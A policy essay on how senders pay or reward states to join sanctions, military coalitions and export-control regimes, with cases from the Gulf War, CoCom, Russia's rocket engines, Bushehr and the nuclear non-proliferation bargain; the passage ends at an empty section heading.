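On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq. The United States wanted Turkey to stop Iraqi oil from crossing its territory by pipeline. It also wanted Arab and Muslim states in the military coalition, so that the campaign would not look like Western colonialism. According to Henke, Washington collected more than $16 billion to distribute to coalition members, with large contributions from Germany, Japan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The table gives her figures for the four states the administration most wanted.

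| State | Payment | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Offer of $8.3 billion in direct aid and $8 billion of military equipment, free oil from Gulf states, a new look at its US textile quotas | Closed the pipeline and let the coalition use its bases |
| Egypt | $7.1 billion of debt to the US forgiven, a $372 million IMF loan, and later US lobbying for creditors to forgive half of a $20 billion debt | Sent 33,600 troops |
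| Syria | About $2.2 billion, and an easing of US sanctions over terrorism | Sent troops |
| Jordan | About $1 billion | Cooperated quietly without joining |

Egypt would probably have joined anyway. Henke calls it a relatively easy recruit, and the deal with its other creditors came in May 1991, after the war ended. The money may have enlarged Egypt's contribution, but it looks mostly like a reward.

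Turkey is harder to judge. It closed the pipeline within about two days of the UN vote, long before any large sum could have arrived. Its leaders may have counted on being paid, since Washington was already courting them, but the timing suggests they also had their own reasons. The aid more plausibly helped with the later use of Turkish bases and the months of lost trade. Turkish politicians complained for years that the money had not covered their country's losses.

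Jordan is the best example of compensation. It depended heavily on Iraq, and King Hussein risked an uprising if he openly sided with the United States. The $1 billion payment could make quiet cooperation affordable but could not remove that danger, and Jordan stayed out of the coalition. The evidence for what the money bought is thin, because Henke's only source for the figure is one US government paper.

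Henke works mainly from archives and interviews, and looks at who approached whom, what a government asked for and what reasons officials gave in private. If a state volunteers and asks only for equipment, it probably shares the aim. If Washington has to ask and the state wants something unrelated in return, the payment probably mattered. Henke warns that donors and recipients both prefer secrecy, so some of her conclusions may change as more records open.

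### Paying for troops

Colombia's part in the Korean War is an unusually clear case of a payment changing a state's behaviour. In September 1950 its president, a fervent anti-communist, offered one frigate. He added 1,068 ground troops only after Washington said it would cover the costs, which came to $500,000 a month. A subsidy was enough because Colombia wanted to fight but could not afford to.

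Other governments in the same war wanted something in return. Turkey hoped for NATO membership, and Thailand's prime minister told his parliament, "we will get various things in return." In Vietnam, Australia and New Zealand asked for no money, while South Korea received roughly $1 billion in pay and allowances between 1965 and 1970. The United States still saved money, paying $5,000 to $7,800 a year for each South Korean soldier and about $13,000 for each of its own.

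The Iraq War of 2003 is the most studied case. Newnham (2008), in *Coalition of the Bribed and Bullied?*, finds that the United States recruited some states with aid and access to its market and threatened others with economic sanctions, and that these tactics often worked. Henke shows how varied the rewards were. Poland received just under $1 billion between 2003 and 2007 to lead a multinational division. Bulgaria had lobbied for years for the US Commerce Department to recognise it as a market economy, and the department did so three weeks before the invasion.

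Statistical tests give less support to the idea that Washington bought its allies. *Buying Friends?* (Riegler, Lis and Hisarciklilar, 2017) studied 115 countries, 30 of which sent troops to Iraq between 2003 and 2009. It measured each country's trade with the United States, American investment there and American aid, all relative to the size of its economy. For each measure it used the level in 2001 and the change since then, treating the change as a stand-in for what Washington had promised. Countries whose trade with the United States grew more were more likely to take part. Neither aid nor investment made participation more likely, and growth in economic aid was associated with a lower chance of joining.

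The trade result is fragile. Riegler and colleagues repeated the test for six periods of different lengths, and growth in trade was significant at the 5% level in only two. A country's trade may also have grown because it joined the coalition. The aid result has problems too. The data leave out nine coalition members, including Georgia, which according to Henke received about $125 million for training and equipment. Riegler and colleagues also point out that many of the largest aid recipients are African countries that sent nobody and had security problems of their own.

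Former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, were much more likely to join. They wanted American protection against Russia, and many would probably have joined for smaller payments or none. Payments could still have decided a few cases while making little difference on average.

The largest offer to fail was the one made to Turkey. The United States wanted to send about 60,000 troops through Turkey into northern Iraq. It offered a $4 billion grant, which Turkey could exchange for a $34 billion loan at about half the market interest rate, plus $2 billion in military aid, $1 billion of oil and easier access to the American market. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament rejected the deployment. The war was deeply unpopular in Turkey, and money for the treasury did little to help members of parliament with their voters.

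### Exemptions in the EU's sanctions on Russia

EU sanctions need the agreement of every member government, and the sanctions on Russia lapse unless all of them agree to renew them every six months. A single government can therefore block a decision, and the EU has usually dealt with this by granting exemptions.

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed ending imports of Russian oil. Hungary, which gets Russian crude through the Druzhba pipeline, refused for almost four weeks. EU leaders then agreed to ban oil that arrives by sea, about two-thirds of what the EU was buying from Russia, and to exempt pipeline oil with no fixed end date. The exemption also benefited Slovakia and the Czech Republic, and Bulgaria could keep importing Russian crude by sea until the end of 2024. Hungary held up the final text for a few more days, until the other governments dropped Patriarch Kirill, the head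 of the Russian Orthodox Church, from the proposed sanctions list.

The exemption changed Hungary's behaviour. Hungary had the power to block the ban and used it until it got the exemption. It is harder to tell whether it would have settled for less. Hungary threatened several times to block a sanctions renewal but by the end of 2025 had never done so. It relented in January 2025 after the Commission issued a statement on energy security, and in March 2025 after the EU took several people off its sanctions list.

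The exemption helped a government that wanted to stop buying Russian oil, but gave a reluctant one a reason to continue. The Czech Republic paid for more capacity on a pipeline from Italy and stopped taking Russian pipeline oil in 2025. Hungary's refineries relied more on Russian crude in 2024 than before the invasion, and they bought it at a discount that most of their competitors had given up. The American exceptions for buyers of Iranian oil in 2012 were better designed, because a country had to keep cutting its purchases to keep its exception.

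### What another member adds, and who bears the cost

To decide how much to pay for a new member, a sender needs to know what the member would add. In *Brothers in Arms*, Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues (2023) estimate this for the sanctions on Iran in 2012 and on Russia in 2014. They use trade data from 2000 to 2019 to estimate how much the sanctions raised the cost of trading in each sector, then put those costs into a model of the world economy with 65 sectors and 141 countries or regions, in which wages, prices and trade routes adjust. They then change the coalition's membership and solve the model again. The table shows the target's estimated loss of real income.

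| Scenario | Iran | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual coalition, actual sanctions | 1.90% | 1.44% |
| The same sanctions with China added | 3.33% | 1.76% |
| The same sanctions by every country | 4.88% | 2.49% |
| Actual coalition, complete embargo | 4.04% | 8.81% |
| Complete embargo by every country | 13.2% | 15.24% |

Adding every other country to the sanctions coalition would have hurt Iran slightly more than a complete embargo by the existing members. The 2014 sanctions on Russia left out most of its energy trade, so tightening them would have mattered far more than recruiting new members. A coalition with narrow rules may therefore do better to agree on stricter ones before it pays for new members.

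On average, a country's sanctions also cost Iran about 20% more, and Russia about 12% more, when the rest of the coalition took part than when the country acted alone. The effect on members' own losses depended on the goods involved. Joint action reduced the average member's loss by 4.5% in the sanctions against Russia, partly because Russia had to cut its prices, but raised it by about 15% in those against Iran, because the members were all looking for other oil at once.

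Few recruits would have added much to Iran's loss. China would have added 1.43 percentage points and India 0.35, while the tenth most useful recruit would have added only 0.02. The lecture notes in *Sanctions Enforcement* explain that winning over a third party can cost the sender more than that party's support is worth. This would be true of most countries on this list, but is much less likely to be true of China.

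Joining the sanctions would have cost China only about 0.03% of its income in either case, which is too little to explain why it stayed out. China did not share the coalition's aims, and a fund to cover its losses would not have changed that.

Chowdhry and colleagues also calculate the transfers needed to equalise the burden as a share of income. In a simplified example, sanctions cost a large country 0.1% of an income of $1,000 billion, a medium-sized country 0.5% of $100 billion, and a small neighbour of the target 2% of $50 billion. Together they lose $2.5 billion, or 0.217% of their combined income. For each country to lose 0.217%, the large country has to pay about $1.17 billion, with $0.28 billion going to the medium-sized country and $0.89 billion to the small one. The full model applies the same rule but lets prices adjust.

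On this basis, members would have had to transfer $2.9 billion to equalise the burden of the Iran sanctions and $4.9 billion for the Russia sanctions, of which the United States would have paid $1.7 billion and $2.7 billion respectively. Lithuania would have received 0.65% of its GDP because of its trade with Russia, and Greece 0.15% of its GDP because it had bought Iranian oil. A press release for the published version of the study, on the German science news service idw, puts the Iran fund at only $591 million. That is probably a mistake, because the release's totals for individual countries match the earlier figures, in which the American share alone is nearly three times as large.

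These sums are small for what they would achieve. The fund for the Russia sanctions would have cost less than the direct aid Washington offered Turkey alone in 1990. This is partly because the 2014 sanctions on Russia were much lighter than the embargo on Iraq, but the gap also suggests that buying a country's political support costs much more than compensating it for lost trade.

Equal burdens may not hold a coalition together. The model measures a country's average loss, but the pressure on a government comes from the few firms that lose most. The model also leaves out what a member could earn by defecting while the others hold back. And it assumes that a newcomer applies the same sanctions as everyone else and that no existing member leaves, assumptions that fail when coalitions break up.

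### Why larger coalitions have not reliably done better

For a long time, the evidence suggested that larger coalitions did not succeed more often, even though more members should mean heavier losses for the target. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, Drezner (2000) reviewed the statistical studies and found none with a significant positive link between cooperation and success, and at least four in which the successful cases had the least cooperation. A poor measure of cooperation does not obviously explain this result, because in his 110 cases the senders accounted for 18% of the target's trade when nobody helped the lead state and 56% when cooperation was significant.

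Drezner considers three explanations. Senders may look for partners mainly in disputes so important that the target won't give way. The partners may unite around a principle, such as the return of conquered territory, that leaves no room for compromise. Or the coalition may reach agreement and then fail to keep it. He concludes that the evidence supports the third explanation and not problems of bargaining.

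Firms can keep trading after their government has joined the sanctions. After the UN imposed sanctions on Yugoslavia in 1992, more than a thousand lorries crossed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week. A government can limit such trade with inspections but can't stop it. Drezner thinks backsliding, in which a government itself openly drops the sanctions, is the more serious danger because it spreads.

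His example is the US grain embargo on the Soviet Union, which President Carter announced in January 1980 after the invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days later, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to take advantage of it. Argentina was reluctant but went along because it believed the others would. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and it dropped out. Australia and Canada then increased their own sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

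A target that expects coalition members to backslide can wait. Drezner therefore finds that a coalition does worse than a sender acting alone if it has no international organisation behind it, and better if it has one. The disadvantage of lacking an organisation may not apply to technology denial, which can succeed without a concession from the target. But backsliding would be just as harmful, and the target might well offer members more to defect.

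Later studies with better data are more favourable to coalitions. Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, used a new dataset that includes threatened as well as imposed sanctions, so it counts cases where the target gave in before sanctions were imposed. They found that multilateral sanctions succeed more often than unilateral ones, and that the advantage depends on how many issues are in dispute and whether an international institution is involved. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, then tested which factors stay important when the statistical model changes. International institutions and severe costs to the target were the most consistent.

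Which states join also seems to matter more than how many do. McLean and Whang (2010), in *Friends or Foes?*, find that sanctions are more likely to succeed when the target's major trading partners support them, and that cooperation may matter less when the sender is the target's main trading partner. That fits the estimates for China. Early's argument about allies implies that the target's major trading partners are also the hardest to recruit.

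### How organisations hold members in

According to Drezner, organisations prevent backsliding in three ways. They can pass side payments to wavering members, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. Regular meetings reassure each government that the others are still taking part. A government can also cite an organisation's decision to firms at home that want to resume trading. In 1994, for instance, Japan was reluctant to sanction North Korea without UN backing, partly because some Japanese parties had embarrassing financial links to a pro-North Korean association. A UN decision would have made it easier for politicians to act despite those links.

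A member that defects also damages the organisation, which it may need for other purposes. In the model, an organisation makes the member benefit larger and more credible, and it raises the chance of detecting defection by sharing information.

Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) had already found that governments cooperate more when an international organisation calls for sanctions and when the leading sender visibly bears costs of its own. She reasons that a sender that is losing money has shown it means to continue, so its partners worry less about being left alone. Washington sent the opposite message in 1982, when it kept selling grain to the Soviet Union while asking Europeans to abandon a pipeline.

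Martin's case study of the Falklands War shows how an organisation makes linkage possible. After Argentina seized the islands in April 1982, the European Community banned Argentine imports, although only Britain had much at stake. Martin argues that the other members went along partly because they were also bargaining with Britain over the Community's budget and farm prices, and could expect something in return. Italy and Ireland still dropped out at the first renewal in May.

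It is difficult to say how much of this is due to organisations. Governments tend to take a dispute to an organisation when they already largely agree, so a coalition backed by one may have been stronger from the start. None of these statistical studies can fully rule that out. The cases are better evidence here, since Argentina in 1980 and Italy in 1982 faced a similar temptation and Italy at least kept to the ban for a month.

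Drezner also doubts that a coalition can hold its members by punishing those that leave, because once a member has gone the others have little reason to bear the burden of punishing it. He concludes that only inducements can keep governments in. The threats to foreign banks since 2012 have worked better than this suggests, but they targeted companies, and their governments often stayed outside the sanctions.

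### Holding out, renewal and rewards for defectors

In September 1950 George Marshall, the US defence secretary, warned that giving supplies to partners in Korea without asking for anything back would set a pattern for later coalitions. Henke's cases suggest he was right. The three objections to side payments that follow differ in strength.

The most serious problem with side payments is that a state can refuse to cooperate in order to raise its price. A year after Marshall's warning, South Africa threatened to pull out of Korea unless it got new jets. The United States sold it aircraft that normally cost $58,000 for $5,447 each. Henke explains that the leading state reveals how much it cares through every phone call and visit, while the partner can hide how little it would accept. This is in tension with Martin's finding, because the visible sacrifices that reassure a partner also show it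 how much it can ask for.

How much a state can demand depends on how easily the sender can do without it. South Africa got good terms in the Korean War because Washington wanted as many countries as possible to take part after China entered. Between 2010 and 2015, when NATO allies were lukewarm about sending more troops to Afghanistan, the United States spent an average of about $85,000 a year on each foreign soldier there, compared with about $17,000 in Iraq between 2003 and 2006, although the costs of the two operations are not strictly comparable. In a technology denial coalition built on a chokepoint, each supplier is close to indispensable, so the sender should expect to pay a lot.

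Denial coalitions are meant to last for decades, which makes this problem worse. Drawing on Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Drezner notes that governments bargain harder when they expect an agreement to last, because they will benefit from a better share for longer.

Senders have some defences. Henke's earlier article, *The Politics of Diplomacy* (2017), argues that a dense network of diplomatic and institutional ties helps American officials learn what a potential partner really wants. A coalition can also change its voting rules so that no single member is indispensable. The EU did this in December 2025, when a majority used emergency powers to keep the Russian central bank's assets frozen indefinitely over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia. The ban on Russian imports and exports still needed unanimous renewal.

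The second objection is that the sender has to keep paying. It does, because a payment it can't stop gives the state no reason to go on complying. The harder problem is that both sides have to believe the next instalment will be paid. Poland reportedly lost interest in Iraq when its firms didn't get the reconstruction contracts they expected and Washington refused to drop the visa requirement for Polish visitors. Henke adds that paid partners may do as little as they can get away with, since the leader can't watch them all the time. In a denial coalition, that would mean lax enforcement. Each renewal also gives a state another chance to hold out, as Hungary did every six months.

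The third objection is that payments reward bad behaviour and teach others to copy it. Syria obtained relief from sanctions that the United States had imposed over terrorism. Nigeria's president asked for help with his country's debt when Washington wanted more troops for Darfur, and in 2005 creditors agreed to cut it by 60%. The American ambassador told Henke that Nigeria had not met the requirements, although other campaigns for debt relief were also under way. In July 2025 Slovakia held up a new package of EU sanctions for weeks, until the Commission gave it written assurances about gas supplies. Slovakia had seen Hungary succeed with the same tactic, but it also had its own gas interests. No study has measured how often one state's reward leads another to defect.

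Part of the answer is to base payments on measured losses instead of threats. Under Chowdhry and colleagues' formula, Lithuania would receive money because it had stopped trading with Russia, while a state that kept trading would lose little and so receive little. Someone would have to measure the losses, and governments would argue about the figures, as Turkey did after 1991. Chowdhry and colleagues think a permanent system of direct compensation would be hard to set up. In 1998 member states asked the UN for a way to share the cost of sanctions, but it has never created a standing fund.

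## Access to technology as a reward for restraint

A sender that leads in a technology can also reward cooperation with access to it. Like the regular payments discussed earlier, access must be renewed, because machines need spare parts and each new generation of equipment needs new export licences. The sender can therefore stop supplying a state that breaks the rules. Access also costs the sender less than cash, since its companies usually sell the goods at a profit. In the receiving country, firms that depend on the sender's technology have a reason to lobby against firms that trade with the target.

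The sender can't take back know-how once it has shared it, so sharing it is closer to giving a reward in advance. The recipient may also pass the technology to the target or use it to build the capability the coalition wants to limit.

In the compliance model, at the earlier illustrative values and a 0.5 chance of detection, each extra unit of member benefit adds 0.4 to the incentive to comply. But access to technology can also give the state something better to resell, which raises its profit from defecting. If each unit of access raises that profit by more than 0.4 units, the reward backfires. Cash doesn't carry this risk because the state can't profit by reselling it to the target.

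### Aid and exceptions in CoCom

CoCom started work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953. It had no treaty, and members could ignore its decisions without breaking any law. They agreed unanimously on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. The US Office of Technology Assessment, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), credits American economic leverage with holding the group together in its early years. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

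Congress turned this leverage into a formal threat with the Battle Act of October 1951. If a country receiving American aid knowingly allowed a shipment of arms or atomic materials to the Soviet bloc, the president had to end all aid to it. For shipments of oil, transport equipment and other strategic goods, he could continue the aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security.

President Truman used this exception within a year. Britain, France and Italy had let $2.5 million of listed goods, including rolling-mill equipment and ball bearings, go to the Soviet bloc under contracts that predated the embargo. In a letter in the Truman Library (1952), he told Congress that aid would continue, because ending it would endanger a $25 billion investment in Western defence over $2.5 million of goods already shipped. He had already excused the Netherlands, Italy and Denmark over shipments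 worth $3.3 million, and no president ever cut off aid under the act.

The threat may still have had some effect. When Washington asked the Europeans to freeze their remaining old contracts for a joint review, they cancelled about a quarter of them. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that the State Department's annual report to Congress named countries, products and values, which may have deterred some sales. But Washington had the most to lose by punishing the allies whose cooperation mattered most.

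CoCom's exceptions procedure made membership easier to accept. A government could ask the others to approve a single sale of a listed item, and any member could block the sale. In the early years, American consent to these requests also gave the president grounds for continuing aid under the Battle Act. Later the procedure became a regular channel for trade. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, mostly for computers. Members rejected only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases.

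These approval rates probably make CoCom look looser than it was, because governments had little reason to submit hopeless requests and settled some difficult cases privately. A member could declare a "national interest" exception and sell despite a refusal, but a State Department official counted only about 12 such cases in 30 years. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, CoCom stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*.

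Exceptions also created resentment because the United States, which had the strictest list, requested many of them. American exporters received 500 of the 1,035 exceptions approved in 1978, while American officials were the slowest to answer other countries' requests. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that members blocked rivals' sales until they could make the same product themselves. Yet European and Japanese officials found CoCom useful even after American aid had ended. West German officials thought it made Japan more careful, and Japan could cite the list when it wanted to refuse a Soviet or Chinese request.

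Access to American technology also gave the United States leverage. It required foreign companies to get its permission before re-exporting American goods, and the National Academies explain that allies accepted this at first because many advanced products had no other source. By the 1980s, such products were often available elsewhere. Canada, France and Britain had passed laws to protect their companies from American controls, and buyers could avoid the paperwork by choosing non-American suppliers.

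### Easier licences for countries outside CoCom

Newly industrialising countries were also learning to make goods on CoCom's list. Members could give up controlling those goods or bring the new producers into the control system. Section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act, described in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), offered easier American licensing to non-members that adopted similar controls. CoCom wanted a cooperating country to issue documents certifying the destination of its imports, control re-exports of CoCom goods, control its own exports of the same kinds of goods, allow checks on buyers before and after shipment, and help with enforcement, including in free-trade zones.

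Washington granted the benefits in stages as a country made progress. Most were worth little, but the valuable ones let companies ship many goods without separate licences, or re-export them without getting Washington's approval again.

| Country | First benefits | Valuable benefits by late 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | All except the newest licence, reserved for trade within CoCom |
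| Sweden | July 1987 | None |
| Finland | August 1987 | The same as Switzerland |
| Singapore | October 1987 | None |
| Austria | December 1987 | Re-export to China; the rest expected by the end of 1990 |
| South Korea | Due in late 1990 | None |

The reward was weak partly because only the United States offered it. Most other CoCom members rarely restricted trade in these goods with countries outside the Soviet bloc and China, so they had no easier treatment to offer. The National Academies also found no real penalty for refusing to cooperate. South Korea signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989.

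Several countries cooperated anyway, although it is hard to say how much the licences contributed. The foreign direct product rule of the time fell most heavily on industrialised countries outside CoCom, and the National Academies' earlier study named Switzerland, Sweden, Austria, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. Section 5(k) partly rewarded these countries by easing burdens that Washington had imposed. Promising to remove a restriction is nearly the same as threatening to keep it, and the dates of the grants can't show which of the two influenced these countries.

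### The Toshiba–Kongsberg breach

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, began selling the Soviet Union milling machines that could cut smoother, quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the computer controls. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* lists four machines costing $17.4 million. Japan's trade ministry believed the machines were a simpler model that CoCom allowed. According to the National Academies, Japan's export control system relied largely on firms to fill in their applications truthfully.

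CoCom was poorly equipped to catch the deception. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes a permanent staff of about a dozen people and a yearly budget of roughly $500,000. A former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the sale reported it at the end of 1985. The ministry asked Toshiba Machine about the allegation and accepted its denial. The case became public only in 1987, six years after the sale began.

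Members of Congress then proposed trade penalties against both companies. President Reagan opposed the bills, arguing that the real problem lay in allied governments' control systems (Reagan Library, 1987). His administration declined to renew one Toshiba company's distribution licence, according to a government paper in the CIA archive (1987). The CIA's *The Toshiba Case* recounts that State and Defense Department officials also used intelligence on the sale to press Japan and Norway for reform.

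Lachica and Browning (1988), in *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, report that Japan raised the maximum prison term for export-control violations from one year to five and planned to double its screening staff to 103. In addition, 2,187 Japanese companies had begun teaching employees the new rules. Other members could no longer excuse their own sales by saying that Japan would sell the goods anyway. Norway also strengthened its law, and Kongsberg was broken up.

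In January 1988 CoCom's 16 members agreed on an American plan that traded stricter enforcement for easier access to technology. They would raise penalties, hire inspectors and share intelligence, and the control list would be shortened. The changes could eliminate up to 36,000 of the 104,000 export licences the United States issued each year, and about 10,000 more for trusted countries outside the group. That August Congress still banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred the US government from buying from their parent companies for the same period.

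The threat of penalties against one of Japan's largest companies probably did more to change Japanese enforcement than the promise of fewer licences. The offer of easier access may have mattered more to the Europeans, who had done nothing wrong in this case and wanted a shorter list of controlled goods. The reforms were tested for only a few years, because CoCom dissolved on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member decide on its own licences, and no other member can veto them.

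### Russia's rocket engines for India

In January 1991 Glavkosmos, the trading arm of the Soviet space programme, agreed to sell India's space agency cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to make more. India wanted the engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, to launch heavy satellites into high orbits. The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to limit exports that could help a country build missiles. India replied that such engines are poorly suited to missiles because they take too long to fuel. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on both agencies.

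In July 1993 Russia agreed not to transfer the technology. In September, Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed agreements in which Russia promised to follow the missile regime's guidelines. In return, the United States allowed Russian rockets to launch up to eight commercial satellites into geostationary orbit by the end of 2000. Washington controlled this market because most commercial satellites contained American parts and needed American export licences to travel to a Russian launch site. NASA also agreed to pay Russia $400 million over several years for joint work in space, and Russia became a partner in the International Space Station.

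Both sides largely kept the bargain. NASA paid, Russian rockets entered the commercial market, and Washington later raised the launch quota before dropping it. Russia eventually sold India seven finished engines instead of the means to produce them. India first launched a rocket with a Russian engine in 2001 and did not successfully fly an engine of its own until January 2014. The bargain probably caused part of that delay, although India might have struggled anyway with a technology that few countries have mastered, and some know-how may have reached it before the transfers stopped.

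Russia maintained its restraint towards India and joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995. In 1998 and 1999, however, the United States penalised Russian institutes and companies for allegedly helping Iran's missile and nuclear programmes. The bargain had secured the Russian government's decision on one large contract but had done less to control many small institutes that needed money.

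Cooperation in space also made the United States dependent on Russia. In 2000 Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia for the space station unless the president certified that Russia was not helping Iran acquire missiles or weapons of mass destruction. By 2005 NASA was preparing to retire the space shuttle and would need seats on Russian spacecraft, so Congress relaxed the restriction. A threat to withdraw access weakens once the sender needs the partnership as much as the other side does.

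### Ukraine and the Bushehr reactor

Turboatom, a factory in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv, had a contract worth about $45 million to supply turbine equipment for the nuclear power station that Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. The United States feared that the project would help Iran move closer to a nuclear weapon. In March 1998, during a visit by Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, Ukraine announced that it would withdraw from the project.

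The United States offered Ukraine a nuclear cooperation agreement, which American law requires before US companies can export reactors or fuel. It also supported Ukraine's entry into the Missile Technology Control Regime, which made it easier for the two countries to cooperate on rockets, and promised to help find new business for Kharkiv.

Official cooperation came fairly quickly. Ukraine joined the missile regime in 1998, and the nuclear agreement took effect in 1999. But a Ukrainian reactor didn't receive its first American test assemblies until 2005, and American fuel became a large part of the country's supply only after Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014. The promised business in Kharkiv fell well short of local hopes. The benefits went mainly to the national government and the energy sector, while the factory that gave up the contract got much less.

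Ukraine never returned to the Bushehr project, but a Russian manufacturer supplied the turbine, and the plant began feeding Iran's grid in 2011. Ukraine's withdrawal may have added delay and expense, though Bushehr had so many other problems that the withdrawal's effect is hard to isolate. Ukraine's promise also did not prevent diversion elsewhere. In 2005 Ukrainian prosecutors disclosed that smugglers had shipped twelve Kh-55 cruise missiles, a type designed to carry nuclear warheads, from Ukraine to Iran in 2001.

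Both bargains involved large contracts that the sender could easily watch, so it would almost certainly have detected open defection. They show that access to technology can persuade a government to give up a particular sale, but they are not good evidence that it will persuade a government to police smaller transactions for years afterwards.

### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) offers a similar deal to almost every country. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Article IV, all parties promise to support "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement in which only states with certified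 AI regulation could import advanced chips.

The clause on civilian technology originated with the states that would give up the option of building nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), many other governments objected to permanently dividing states into those with nuclear weapons and those without. Some of the objectors could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft from 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968 with the promises on civilian technology included.

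The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a trade of this kind. He argues that the United States was not committed to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Both accounts may be partly right. The promise of help won support for the treaty, but states have little reason to join for a reward they can also get as outsiders.

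The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is a weak reward for restraint. It provides training, equipment and expert advice on uses ranging from cancer treatment to power reactors. The main condition is IAEA membership, so Pakistan receives help although it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has nuclear weapons. The agency can withdraw help, but the threat is modest. In 2007 its board cut 22 of its 55 projects involving Iran after UN sanctions, and Iran continued to enrich uranium.

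Governments that export reactors and fuel have more to withhold. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates conditions on their nuclear sales. Stafford and Trager cite Rebecca Gibbons's 2020 finding that most major suppliers then made their help depend on recipients joining non-proliferation agreements, and that the prospect of help persuaded some states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1992 the group began requiring most customers to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, not only facilities bought from its members.

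The Nuclear Suppliers Group weakened its condition for nuclear trade in 2008, when it exempted India at Washington's request. India accepted inspections at its civilian reactors, but it kept its weapons and did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The exemption brought more of India's nuclear industry under inspection, and it also showed that a country important enough to the sender could get nuclear technology without the restraint required of others.

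About forty countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Alliances, sanctions and the expense of a weapons programme also explain this gap, so it doesn't show how much was achieved by offering civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, concedes in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* that the non-proliferation regime failed to stop several countries, but he still considers it one of the world's last sources of stability.

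### Whether civilian help raises the risk of weapons

Civilian nuclear help can lower the cost of a weapons programme. It trains engineers, gives them experience with radioactive materials and sometimes supplies facilities that can produce the fuel for a bomb. A government that once saw a weapon as out of reach may then decide to try to build one.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that states that received more peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire nuclear weapons, especially if they faced security threats. It also found that members of the NPT were less likely to start a programme.

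In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if the IAEA itself gave them technical help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes that make and handle reactor fuel. This is troubling because such help is the reward the system officially offers for peaceful use.

Reverse causation is the most serious objection. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to seek civilian help first, as cover or as training. Fuhrmann, like Brown and Kaplow, tries to allow for this statistically, but no one can observe when a government first privately wanted a weapon. Few countries have ever pursued nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can also change an estimate considerably.

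The kind of nuclear help matters too. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) finds that sensitive assistance, such as help with enriching uranium or designing a weapon, makes a state more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He has argued against treating all civilian help as equally dangerous. A hospital's radiation equipment and an enrichment plant are both nuclear technology, but only the plant produces material for a bomb. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons. It argues that these programmes bring foreign scrutiny and give governments more to lose from sanctions.

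The studies measure how help affects its recipients, but a sender also needs to know how many states joined the bargain because of the offer. In a made-up example, 30 of 100 states would join a non-proliferation treaty without any offer of technology. Each member has a 4% chance of starting a weapons programme and each outsider a 10% chance, so the expected number of programmes is 8.2. An offer of civilian help brings in another 50 states but raises the risk for every member to 6%. The expected number still falls, to 6.8. With these risks, the offer reduces the expected number only if it attracts more than 15 additional members. Gibbons's finding suggests that the real offer did attract some states, but nobody has a reliable count.

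The evidence therefore favours offering reactors, fuel and medical equipment while withholding the processes that turn civilian material into bombs. Supplying goods rather than know-how also gives the supplier lasting leverage when the recipient's reactor depends on imported fuel, whereas an enrichment plant would reduce that leverage.

### Sharing as an alternative to racing

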